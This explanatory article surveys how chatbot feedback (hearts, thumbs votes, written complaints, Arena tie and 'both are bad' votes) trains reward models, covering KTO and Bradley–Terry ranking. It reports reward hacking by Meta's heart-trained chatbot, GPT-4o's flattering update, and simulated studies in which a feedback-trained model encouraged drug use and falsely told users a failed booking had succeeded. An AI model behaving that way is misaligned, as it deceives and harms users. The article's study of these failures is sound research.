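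Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive version. These percentages are hard to interpret because scores learned from comparisons have no zero point. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a better idea of the size of the drops. For replies with the average scores in the table, it predicts that an annotator would prefer the baseline's reply to the moderate version's 52% of the time, and to the aggressive version's 56% of the time.

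The gain in hearts is statistically significant for both versions, though only narrowly for the moderate one. Its 9.7% increase adds only about 97 hearts per million prompts to a baseline of about 1,000. The paper's 95% confidence interval for that increase runs from about 0.7% to 19%, compared with 19% to 37% for the aggressive version. Both intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one person can send many prompts, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

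The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Replies became more cheerful without becoming much longer, and the chatbot started ending conversations. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. This is *reward hacking*, earning a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. The researchers reported visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version, but in one of their comparisons of the moderate version with the baseline, the higher-scoring reply answers a greeting with a goodbye.

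Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. People rarely give a heart to a question asked halfway through a conversation, even if it leads to a better answer later. Counting the lack of a heart as negative therefore penalises useful intermediate steps as well as refusals.

### The thumbs-down data Meta left out

Meta also had thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Before choosing hearts, Han and colleagues checked how each reaction on a user's first day related to whether that user was still active 8 to 14 days later. They controlled for factors such as how many prompts the user sent that day.

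A ten-point increase in the rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying (an odds ratio of 1.08). The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up (1.05) and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down (0.93). An odds ratio of 0.93 is equivalent in size to 1.075 in the other direction, so thumbs-down was almost as strongly associated with retention as hearts were, and more strongly than thumbs-up. However, retention doesn't measure harm, since people may keep using a chatbot that is bad for them.

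The researchers gave three reasons for choosing hearts: there were enough of them, they were linked to long-term satisfaction, and their meaning was clear. But the meaning of a missing heart is not clear. None of the three reasons explains why thumbs-down couldn't have been a second label.

Meta's researchers tested whether a reward model can learn from separate positive and negative labels instead of comparisons. They used a public dataset from Anthropic in which people had chosen the more helpful of two replies. From each pair they kept one reply at random, labelled 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost, to imitate thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on unrelated conversations. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at predicting people's choices than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples.

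This result supports training on thumbs votes, but it doesn't support counting silence as negative. Every 0 in the test was a reply that someone had seen and rejected in favour of another, whereas most of the zeros in the P[Love] data involved no such judgement.

Han and colleagues did not train the same reward with hearts, thumbs-down and silence as three separate classes. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much of the bias against refusals came from merging objections with silence and how much from users' dislike of refusals. The live results also cover only hearts, so they don't show whether users gave more or fewer thumbs-down to the versions trained on P[Love].

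### Later work on silence and objections

No later study seems to have made this exact comparison, but several have changed part of the design. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's later work on chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained separate models to predict hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback and whether the user would continue the conversation. Each used a label of 1 if the user responded in that way and 0 if not. Silence therefore still counted as 0, but in the thumbs-down model it meant only that the user hadn't objected.

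The researchers used only the thumbs-up and continuation models, which had performed most reliably, and only to help select training examples. They therefore never tested the thumbs-down model as a way to reduce harm. They judged all these models unsuitable as direct rewards. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did react to the final answer, so the thumbs models favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common.

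Wang, Yang and colleagues kept approvals as the only recorded response but stopped treating silence as negative. Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates two probabilities for each reply: y, that the user likes it, and t, that the user would respond. If the user is silent, the probability that they liked the reply anyway is

y(1 − t) / (1 − yt)

If y is 80% and t is 10%, this comes to 78%, so training treats the silent reply as 78% positive and 22% negative. If t is 90%, silence is much more informative, and the reply counts as only 29% positive.

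The researchers tested this on existing datasets of rated replies by hiding most of the ratings to simulate silence. On a dataset rated for severity of harm, a reward model that counted silence as negative explained 55% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 79% for ImplicitRM. A chatbot trained with the ImplicitRM reward also scored higher on the safety test HarmBench, 0.93 compared with 0.84.

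This is the best evidence that counting silence as negative can make a chatbot less safe, but the simulated conditions were easier than real use. The simulated users approved of replies according to how harmless they were, whereas Meta's users rarely approved of refusals. The simulated users also responded to at least 10% of the replies they liked. If Meta AI's users liked half of its replies, they gave hearts to only 0.2% of those. The method also has to work out y and t from approvals alone, which is difficult because a reply can get the same number of approvals whether many people like it and few of them respond, or few people like it and most of them respond.

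Using objections doesn't necessarily produce a better chatbot either. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), people guided a model through a game of selecting abstract shapes. The model classified their comments as positive, negative or, in some versions, neutral. Versions that learned only from positive comments did better than those that also learned from negative ones, and the best went from winning 31% of games to 82%. The researchers suggest that an objection rules out one move without showing which of the many others is right. That matters less for preventing harm, where the aim is often to rule out a reply. The versions also used different training methods, so the negative comments may not fully explain the gap.

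Objections can also be less reliable than approvals. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) reports that the developers of a Chinese medical assistant checked a sample of its users' reactions and judged 96% of likes reasonable but only 76% of dislikes. Some harmful replies may also not get a thumbs-down. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) reports that in interface tests, some participants who were given a potentially harmful answer skipped the thumbs buttons and looked for another way to report it.

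Peng and colleagues came closest to treating objections as a separate class. They graded what users typed after a reply on a scale from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, dropped most of the neutral cases, and trained a reward model on the remaining 186,000. But users also complained about refusals that were correct, so the researchers found and corrected 572 labels based on such complaints. In test cases where refusing was right, the reward model scored the refusal higher only 28.5% of the time without those corrections and 90.4% with them. However, its accuracy on harmless requests, where it should have scored the helpful answer higher, fell from 97% to 72%.

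## Thumbs-down votes and written complaints to chatbots

Unlike hearts, thumbs votes record objections as well as approval. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs votes to the training of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the new version within days because its responses had become too flattering.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that it endorsed harmful and delusional statements. About 500 million people were using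 ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, each with its own weight. The update combined the new reward based on thumbs votes with other changes, including fresher data and changes to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting flattery.

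For example, suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the total is a weighted average, the flattering answer gets the higher total once the thumbs reward has more than about 29% of the weight.

Part of the problem was that people who enjoy flattery don't give it a thumbs-down, even when it harms them. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but penalizing responses that get one can't help if nobody objects. Some users did complain in writing. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes one who begged ChatGPT to stop after it called one of their remarks "deep as hell".

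The decision to launch was a separate failure, because this time OpenAI had objections and overrode them. Some of its expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, and OpenAI went with the users. Its automated tests also looked good, though none of those required for a launch measured flattery. Thumbs votes are one of the measures in such user trials, so OpenAI was partly checking the model with the same signal it had used to train it.

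OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. OpenAI later promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even if users like the model, so users' approval can't offset testers' objections.

Neither statement establishes how much of the flattery came from thumbs votes. OpenAI published no test of the thumbs reward alone and didn't disclose the reward's weight or how it treated unrated answers. The company thinks that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift and that memory made it worse in some cases.

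### How KTO learns from good and bad labels

Thumbs votes don't come in pairs, since a user normally rates one answer and never sees another to the same prompt. This rules out methods that need pairs, such as *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the language model itself instead of training a separate reward model. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who argued that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point.

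KTO first measures how much training has changed the probability of an answer:

r = log(probability under the model in training / probability under the original model)

At the start r is zero for every answer, and it becomes positive for answers that training makes more likely. KTO compares r with a reference point, z₀, which is the average r of the answers the model currently gives. The loss for each labelled answer is

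loss = λ_good × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))], if the label is good

loss = λ_bad × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))], if the label is bad

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry model, and β (0.1 by default) controls how quickly the curve flattens. Training pushes good answers above the reference point and bad answers below it. The model can't reduce the loss on good answers just by drifting further from the original model, because that also raises z₀. Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow, so the researchers estimate it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch.

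This reference point, z₀, measures how far the model has moved from its original version. It resembles the zero point that pairwise comparisons lack, since a single answer can be above or below it, but information about what people find acceptable has to come from the labels.

The weights λ_good and λ_bad let developers count an objection more heavily than an approval. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. For tasks such as preventing toxic answers, they suggest giving the bad examples more total weight than the good ones. If a chatbot has 1,000 thumbs-up, 200 thumbs-down and a λ_good of 1, the recommended λ_bad is usually between 3.3 and 5, but above 5 for preventing toxic answers.

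Approvals can still cancel objections. If an answer receives both kinds of vote, the curve has the same slope for each, so the overall push on r is proportional to

λ_good × (number of thumbs-up) − λ_bad × (number of thumbs-down)

If training gives approvals and objections equal weight, they offset each other, so 300 approvals and 200 objections count the same as 100 approvals and no objections. Usually only one person sees a particular chatbot answer, but training on one answer also changes the probability of similar ones, so votes on similar answers can offset each other too. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO, their method for training on this kind of feedback, settles contradictory feedback in the majority's favour when the weights are equal.

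KTO also gives little weight to labels that contradict what the model has already learned. Its curve is steepest at the reference point, and the slope falls to 7% of its maximum when β(r − z₀) reaches 4. An objection to an answer that training has made much more likely therefore has little effect. The researchers consider this useful when the label is wrong, but warn that KTO may also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn, which could include rare objections to real harm. Google's loss for disliked videos does almost the opposite, pushing hardest against the videos its model is most likely to recommend.

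Unrated answers have no term in KTO's loss, so a correct refusal that nobody votes on isn't penalized, whereas it was under Meta's heart-based reward. But the model also learns nothing from unrated answers, which are the great majority in most chatbots. A developer could still label them all "bad" before training, which would again treat silence as objection.

### KTO compared with DPO since 2024

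In the 2024 experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. On one set of school maths problems, KTO scored 53.5% and DPO scored 40.0%. However, the researchers took their labels from existing comparisons, marking each winner good and each loser bad, so the better of two bad answers counted as good.

Later comparisons have been less one-sided. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained models of four sizes with the same code and data, changing only the method. *Bathys* (2026), a paper on agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web, compares the two methods at two larger sizes.

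| Test | Model size (parameters) | Before | After DPO | After KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (Li) | 0.5 billion | 19.6% | 34.0% | 33.8% |
| School maths | 1.5 billion | 31.2% | 49.1% | 51.2% |
| School maths | 3 billion | 10.7% | 14.4% | 15.3% |
| School maths | 7 billion | 75.8% | 83.9% | 80.2% |
| Web search (*Bathys*) | 9 billion | 53.5% | 49.5% | 57.0% |
| Web search | 27 billion | 65.0% | 63.5% | 66.5% |

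KTO leads in four of the six rows, but mostly by small margins. The web search test had 200 questions, so KTO's lead at 27 billion parameters is six answers. The low maths scores at 3 billion parameters come mainly from answers in the wrong format. Li also tested 19 alternatives to DPO, including KTO, on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and found none significantly better than DPO. The choice of loss function typically changed the score by about one point, while model size changed it by about 50.

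These tests measure correct answers, not harm. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) did use KTO for safety training, in a study of Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. Its researchers found the training unstable, suspected that the reference point was the cause, and proposed a corrected version of KTO.

### Simulated users who reward bad answers

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot learns when thumbs votes are its only reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they used KTO to train a safety-trained version of Llama 3 8B over several rounds. In each round, simulated users talked to the latest version of the model, and the researchers labelled the best-received conversations good and the worst-received bad.

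Some of these users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of answers that gave it. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds.

Other users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the error and tended to object when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. These users had good reason to be unhappy, but their objections penalised honesty. Giving thumbs-down votes more weight would probably have made the chatbot lie sooner.

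The researchers then changed the first setting so that only 2% of users approved of harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and continued to give everyone else appropriate advice. The sensible votes of the other 98% didn't protect the vulnerable users, because the model could tell the two groups' conversations apart.

Williams and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, flag harmful answers during training, and either discarded those answers or labelled them bad. Both approaches often reduced the harm, but neither was clearly better. In the booking test, filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot began talking users out of their trips instead. Scores on standard tests for flattery often did not change after the original training, so adding such a test to OpenAI's launch checks might not have caught the problem.

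The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they don't claim that most real people would vote this way. The experiment shows that training on thumbs votes can teach a model harmful flattery, but not how often this happens in real products. A different training method gave similar results in early tests, so KTO is probably not the cause.

### When users complain in words

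Users can explain what was wrong in a written complaint, but not with a thumbs-down. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* examines complaints in two public collections of conversations: LMSYS, where many people were testing chatbots, and WildChat, where people mostly used them for everyday tasks. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in about 110 conversations. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, compared with 43 of 74 in LMSYS. From the fifth message on, almost all messages contained feedback, and most of it was negative.

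Those figures depend on a broad definition of negative feedback, which includes rephrasing a request or asking for missing information. Under the narrower definition that Peng and colleagues used, only about 17% of WildChat messages were negative.

Refusals made up less than 3% of the chatbots' answers and were about as common among answers that drew complaints as among others, so they were not a major cause of complaints. Praise was a bigger safety concern, because some users praised a chatbot for breaking its safety rules to encourage it to break them again. The researchers therefore concentrated on learning from complaints.

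They used GPT-4o-mini to find complaints automatically, although it was unreliable. When it sorted every message in a conversation into positive, negative or no feedback, its labels matched the researchers' 55% of the time. The same model then wrote new answers, some using the complaint and others using only the original request. The researchers trained two older chatbots, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations for each method. They also tried KTO, treating praised answers as good and criticised answers as bad. The table gives the results for WildChat data, with higher scores being better.

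| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers where users had complained, ignoring the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers where users had complained, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

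Using the complaint gave the best scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users, it gave worse scores than ignoring the complaint. With LMSYS data, the complaint again helped Vicuna on MT-Bench but made no difference to Mistral, and it hurt both models on WildBench. The researchers suggest that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow detailed instructions less closely. Training on new answers to random requests gave the best WildBench scores, so most of the improvement there probably came from imitating a stronger model rather than from knowing where users had complained.

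### Corrections that a judge model overlooks

The evaluation method may also have made complaints look less useful than they are. In the same study, a reward model compared new LMSYS answers that used the complaint with new answers that ignored it. It scored the answers that used the complaint higher only 19% of the time when given just the original request, and 48% when also given the complaint.

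Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) investigated this discrepancy in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They produced 2,000 faulty answers by having a model insert errors, such as swapping cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail, into strong answers to 500 difficult questions. They also collected 1,000 real complaints. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, revised each faulty answer once with the complaint and once without it.

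A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked each revision for the specific problem. Separately, it chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Source of complaint and revising model | Fixed with complaint | Fixed without | Judge preferred revision with complaint | Judge preferred revision without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors, Gemini | 95.6% | 86.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
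| Inserted errors, Qwen | 80.8% | 49.2% | 51.2% | 34.3% |
| Real complaints, Gemini | 89% | 70% | 32.5% | 55.4% |
| Real complaints, Qwen | 53% | 26% | 35.0% | 51.8% |

Using the complaint led to more fixes in all four rows, but the judge favoured the revision made without it in three of them. This could be reasonable, since both revisions may have fixed the problem and one may be better written. But the judge also did badly when only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem. For real complaints, it chose that revision 34% of the time with Gemini and 54% with Qwen, compared with 55% and 81% for inserted errors.

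Revisions made without a complaint were more likely to change style than substance. A pairwise comparison produces one overall verdict, so a polished answer can win even if it still contains the error the user objected to. Checking for that error separately avoids this trade-off.

The figures for real complaints are less certain than those for inserted errors, because the check for fixes agreed less with human annotators. Agreement was 0.24 for real complaints and 0.81 for inserted errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study revised individual answers without training any model on them, so the benefits may not carry over to training.

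The researchers also measured the effect of a complaint's wording. Telling the model only that its answer was wrong, roughly what a thumbs-down conveys, raised the share of answers fixed by about 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen. Describing the problem raised the share by about 6 and 17 points, and explaining how to fix the problem raised it by about 9 and 32. Reducing a written complaint to a negative label therefore discards most of its value.

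Some complaints shouldn't change how a chatbot answers everyone. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan, the original recipe may have been good. The researchers used a model to filter real complaints, and it classified only 48% as applicable to other people asking the same question.

### Abstaining on unclear reactions

Kongsilp's nightly training system treats approval, objection and unclear reactions differently. A model scores each user reaction 100, 80, 20 or 0, or abstains, in which case the agent learns nothing. In the online shopping test, a score of 100 or 80 made the attempt a training example. After a score of 20 or 0, the agent tried again with a hint based on the complaint. If the user approved of the second attempt, the agent learned from it and learned to prefer it to the first.

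The hardest reactions to interpret came from polite users who had given up. One simulated shopper wanted loafers, and when the agent bought nothing, the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The second version of the reader scored this 100. Three of the five agents that relied on this version each learned from one to three such failures on their first night. Their scores fell to 0–3 out of 100 and never recovered.

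Kongsilp's third version scores a reaction only if it is a clear verdict on the result. On 2,622 recorded reactions, the share of give-ups and polite complaints that the reader misclassified as success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%, but the share of plain acceptances it recognised also fell, from 70% to 59%. Model size alone doesn't solve the problem, because a much larger model that helped train the reader misclassified as approval about half of the polite complaints it had written itself.

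With the third version, four of the five agents scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, close to the average of 63 for agents trained on the true outcomes. The fifth had already collapsed after learning from a single give-up. By day 60 the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most a tenth of their examples were failures. They were learning from only about two examples a day, compared with about 20 for the agents trained on true outcomes. Scarcity may explain the decline, but Kongsilp didn't test this by limiting the agents trained on true outcomes to two examples a day.

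The comparison between versions doesn't isolate the effect of abstaining, since all three could abstain and the third was only stricter about it. Kongsilp also changed the nightly training between the two main experiments. When the second version ran with similar changes, two of its five agents collapsed, compared with one of five for the third. The test on recorded reactions wasn't fully independent, because Kongsilp wrote the third version's guidelines after seeing the second fail and included an almost identical example of a polite give-up.

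What the agents learned on their first night is better evidence for caution. Of the 20 shopping agents that relied on any version of the reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven finished with scores of 3 or less. Only one of the other thirteen finished below 28, and that agent had never learned from anything.

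## "Tie" and "both are bad" votes in chatbot comparisons

A thumbs-down is an objection to a single answer. Most pairwise comparisons have no equivalent, because people must pick a winner even when both answers are bad. Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is an exception. Its users type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the first answer, the second answer, "tie" or "both are bad". They learn the models' names only after voting. Arena has more than 10 million monthly users and uses their 82 million votes to rank models on public leaderboards.

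### How the rankings count each vote

Arena records the four possible votes separately, and the dataset of 140,000 conversations in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* has a different value for each. Arena merges "tie" and "both are bad" later, when it turns votes into scores. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), a blog post, reprints code from one of Arena's notebooks that puts both votes in the same table and gives each model half a win for either.

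Suppose two models meet 1,000 times on recipes and 1,000 times on drug doses, with these invented results.

| | Recipes | Drug doses |
|---|---|---|
| Model A is better | 360 | 360 |
| Model B is better | 240 | 240 |
| Tie | 380 | 20 |
| Both are bad | 20 | 380 |
| Model A's wins, counting each draw as half | 560 | 560 |

Model A has the same lead on recipes and drug doses, about 42 points on Arena's scale, although users rejected both answers in 2% of the recipe battles and 38% of the drug-dose battles.

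Arena's later descriptions don't say whether it still counts the votes this way. Its *FAQ* says only that votes feed a Bradley–Terry ranking. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announced newer ranking code, shows all four results going into the formula but doesn't explain how the code converts "both are bad" votes.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* instead codes a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and both a loss and "both are bad" as 0. This separates ties from "both are bad" votes, but a Bradley–Terry ranking fitted to these scores would count each "both are bad" vote as a win for the other model, even though the voter rejected both answers.

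Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, runs a similar ranking called Showdown. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat app that occasionally shows an answer from the user's current model beside one from another model. The user can skip the comparison before seeing either answer, so a skip isn't a judgment of their quality. Users who don't skip choose "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" or "both bad".

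Showdown's "both good" is clearer than Arena's "tie", which could also mean that two answers were equally mediocre. But Showdown's ranking formula uses only 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie, so approving of both answers appears to have the same effect on the ranking as objecting to both.

### How often users reject both answers

"Tie" and "both are bad" votes together make up 30–40% of the votes in the three Arena datasets analysed in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (AI Engineer, 2026), a write-up of a talk by Arena's Peter Gostev, gives separate figures for "both are bad". Gostev counted only battles between the top 25 models, so that weak models wouldn't dominate the results.

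Users rejected both answers in roughly 17–20% of these battles before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The share fell to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, and to about 9% in the latest period. Subtracting these figures from the 30–40% would not give the share of ordinary ties, because the two sets of figures cover different battles.

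The rate also varies by subject. In mathematics it started at around 25–27% and then fell substantially. For software questions from experts, it fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. It fell less in medicine, finance and law. Users may have begun asking harder questions and expecting more, so these declines probably understate how much the models improved.

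A ranking can show that a new model beats an old one more often than it loses, but not whether the new model's answers are good enough to use. Its jokes, for example, may still not be funny enough for anyone to use.

### Why comparisons can't express an objection to both answers

The Bradley–Terry formula has no zero point, because it uses only the difference between two scores. It predicts the same votes for scores of 3 and 2 as for −2 and −3, even if everyone would accept both answers in the first case and reject both in the second.

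Counting "both are bad" as half a win for each side doesn't help. For scores s₁ and s₂, the loss for such a vote is

loss = −½ log σ(s₁ − s₂) − ½ log σ(s₂ − s₁)

where σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. Training on this vote pushes s₁ by ½ − σ(s₁ − s₂) and pushes s₂ by exactly the same amount in the opposite direction. With scores of 3 and 2, the first score gets a push of −0.23 and the second a push of +0.23. A person who rejects both answers therefore raises the score of the worse one.

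A loss that depends only on the difference between two responses' scores cannot capture a "both are bad" vote. Lowering both scores by the same amount leaves the difference, and therefore the loss, unchanged, so training on that loss does not push both scores down.

Treating a tie as a separate outcome doesn't by itself distinguish two good answers from two bad ones. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes two older formulas that give ties their own probability. In one, from 1967, a tie occurs when the gap between the scores is too small for the judge to notice. In both, ties become more likely as the scores get closer, but a tie is just as likely between two high scores as between two low ones with the same gap.

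Only the differences between scores matter, so Arena has to set their overall level by convention. For one set of charts, LMArena fixed an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and calculated every other score relative to it. Showdown fixes Llama 4 Maverick at 1,000. Neither number marks the point at which answers become acceptable.

To use "both are bad" votes fully, a formula would have to depend on the scores themselves. For example, it could treat σ(s) as the probability that a person finds an answer acceptable. If the two judgements were independent, the chance of a "both are bad" vote would be

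P(both are bad) = [1 − σ(s₁)] × [1 − σ(s₂)]

Suppose the probability that a person accepts an answer is the logistic function of its score, and that people judge the two answers independently. The probability of a "both are bad" vote is then the product of the two rejection probabilities, which is 0.6% for scores of 3 and 2, and 84% for scores of −2 and −3. Such a vote would lower both scores. Real judgements are unlikely to be independent, since both models can fail on a hard question, but even this simple formula gives the scores a zero point, at which half of people accept the answer. Labels that mark single answers as harmful or harmless, as in Safe RLHF, can also provide a zero point.

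### Training a reward model without a zero point

The problem is worse for a reward model than for a leaderboard. Arena's models all share one scale, so setting one model's score determines the rest. A reward model learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change its prediction for any comparison. A score of 2 for a recipe and a score of 2 for advice about an overdose may therefore mean different things. The reward model may still learn some consistency between prompts, because it uses the same network for all of them, but the comparisons don't require it.

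Suppose someone asks how to fast for two weeks, both answers contain dangerous instructions, and every voter chooses "both are bad". If developers count each vote as half a win for each answer, the reward model learns to score the two answers equally. If they discard the votes, it learns nothing from them. Either way, it doesn't learn from these votes that advising the person to see a doctor would be better.

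A comparison could teach a chatbot to recommend a doctor if one of the two answers did so and voters preferred it. The missing zero point therefore matters less when the options include a safe answer. RLHF trains a chatbot to give the best of its possible answers to a prompt, and adding the same amount to all their scores doesn't change which one is best. But votes between two dangerous answers don't show how a safe answer compares with them.

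A developer who wants to block bad answers needs a zero point even if the ranking is perfect. If the best answer to a prompt scores 1.5, the developer can't tell from the score alone whether the chatbot should give that answer or decline to respond. The developer would have to check answers on either side of a proposed cutoff, and the right cutoff might differ between prompts.

Developers train on Arena's votes. *How to Post-Train Text-to-Image Models* (Arena, October 2026) describes training image generators on 5 million pairwise votes combined with rewards based on explicit criteria. One of these generators, FLUX.2-dev, reached second place on Arena's image leaderboard. Explicit criteria can rule out an image regardless of the alternative, which a comparison can't do.

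### Draws and easy questions

Counting draws as half wins may also make rankings less accurate. Tang and colleagues tested this on about 160,000 Arena votes covering text, web search and images. They went through the votes in order and predicted each result from the two models' current ratings before updating them. One version updated the ratings after every vote, and the other left them unchanged after a draw. Both versions were still tested on draws, and predicted one when the two models' ratings were close.

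Skipping the updates improved accuracy by a relative 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the rating system. The average gain for a Bradley–Terry system was 1.1%. For Elo, a system designed for chess, accuracy on the image dataset rose from 42.8% to 45.1%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come simply from using fewer votes. Predictions of draws also became more accurate.

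A draw normally moves two ratings closer together because rating systems treat it as evidence that the weaker model is nearly as good as the stronger one. That makes sense in chess, but if a user asks two chatbots for the capital of France, both will probably be right, and the tie reveals little about which is better.

To test whether easy questions explained the result, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely for prompts rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely for those rated 0 for subjectivity. The gap between the competing models' ratings had little effect, with draws only 4–11% less likely even in the tenth of battles with the largest gaps.

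Ameli and colleagues also found that scores explain ties poorly. The two older formulas, which use a single setting for how often ties occur, had errors of more than 10% on Arena's ties. Letting the setting differ between pairs of models reduced the errors about a hundredfold.

Tang and colleagues apparently counted "tie" and "both are bad" votes together, since their analysis has only wins, losses and draws, and they never mention "both are bad". Pooling the votes could hide opposite patterns. Ordinary ties may be common on easy questions because both models succeed, while "both are bad" votes may be common on hard ones because both fail. Gostev's early figures fit this explanation, since users rejected both answers more often in mathematics than overall. If the explanation is right, the link between ordinary ties and easy questions is probably stronger than the pooled figures suggest.

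Pooling the two kinds of vote also makes it less certain that both should be ignored. Ignoring both improved predictions of which model would win, but the researchers didn't test ignoring only one. A "both are bad" vote may be useless for ranking two models but still valuable for judging whether either is good enough.

### Three explanations for a 50–50 vote

Many datasets don't allow draws at all. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove what such forced choices can and can't reveal. They describe the responses to a pair of answers, A and B, with three numbers:

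- μ is the average preference: the share of responses that favour A minus the share that favour B.
- τ is lasting disagreement: how much people differ from one another in their usual preference. It is 0 if everyone has the same tendency and 1 if half always choose A and half always choose B.
- α is the share of responses that express no preference.

The researchers assume that people with no preference pick at random when forced to choose. The share of votes for A is then (1 + μ)/2. Neither τ nor α appears in this formula, so forced votes can be used to estimate the average preference, μ, but not τ or α, however many votes there are.

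A 50–50 vote could come from three different groups. In the first, everyone has a slight preference that changes from moment to moment. In the second, half the people firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B. In the third, nobody has a preference and everyone guesses.

| Group | Forced vote | People who change their answer when asked again | People who abstain if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing preferences | 50–50 | 50% | 0% |
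| Two firm camps | 50–50 | 0% | 0% |
| No preference | 50–50 | 50% | 100% |

Telling all three groups apart requires both an abstain button, which identifies the third group, and asking the same people again, which identifies the second.

The proof gives a simple way to measure lasting disagreement:

τ = 2 × (chance that two different people disagree − chance that one person gives two different answers)

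With two firm camps, two randomly chosen people disagree half the time and nobody changes their answer, so τ is 2 × (0.5 − 0), or 1. In the other two groups, two randomly chosen people also disagree half the time, but each person changes their answer half the time, so τ is 0.

Lopsided votes are ambiguous too. A 70–30 vote for A could mean that 70% of people firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B. It could also mean that 40% prefer A, nobody prefers B, and the other 60% guess, splitting evenly between the two. A developer might have reason to offer different answers to different groups only in the first case.

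Forced votes are even less informative if people with no preference don't choose at random. Suppose 30% of voters prefer A, 30% prefer B, and 40% have no preference but always click the first answer shown. If A always comes first, it wins 70–30 even though A and B are equally popular. An abstain button would reveal the even split, but more forced votes would not.

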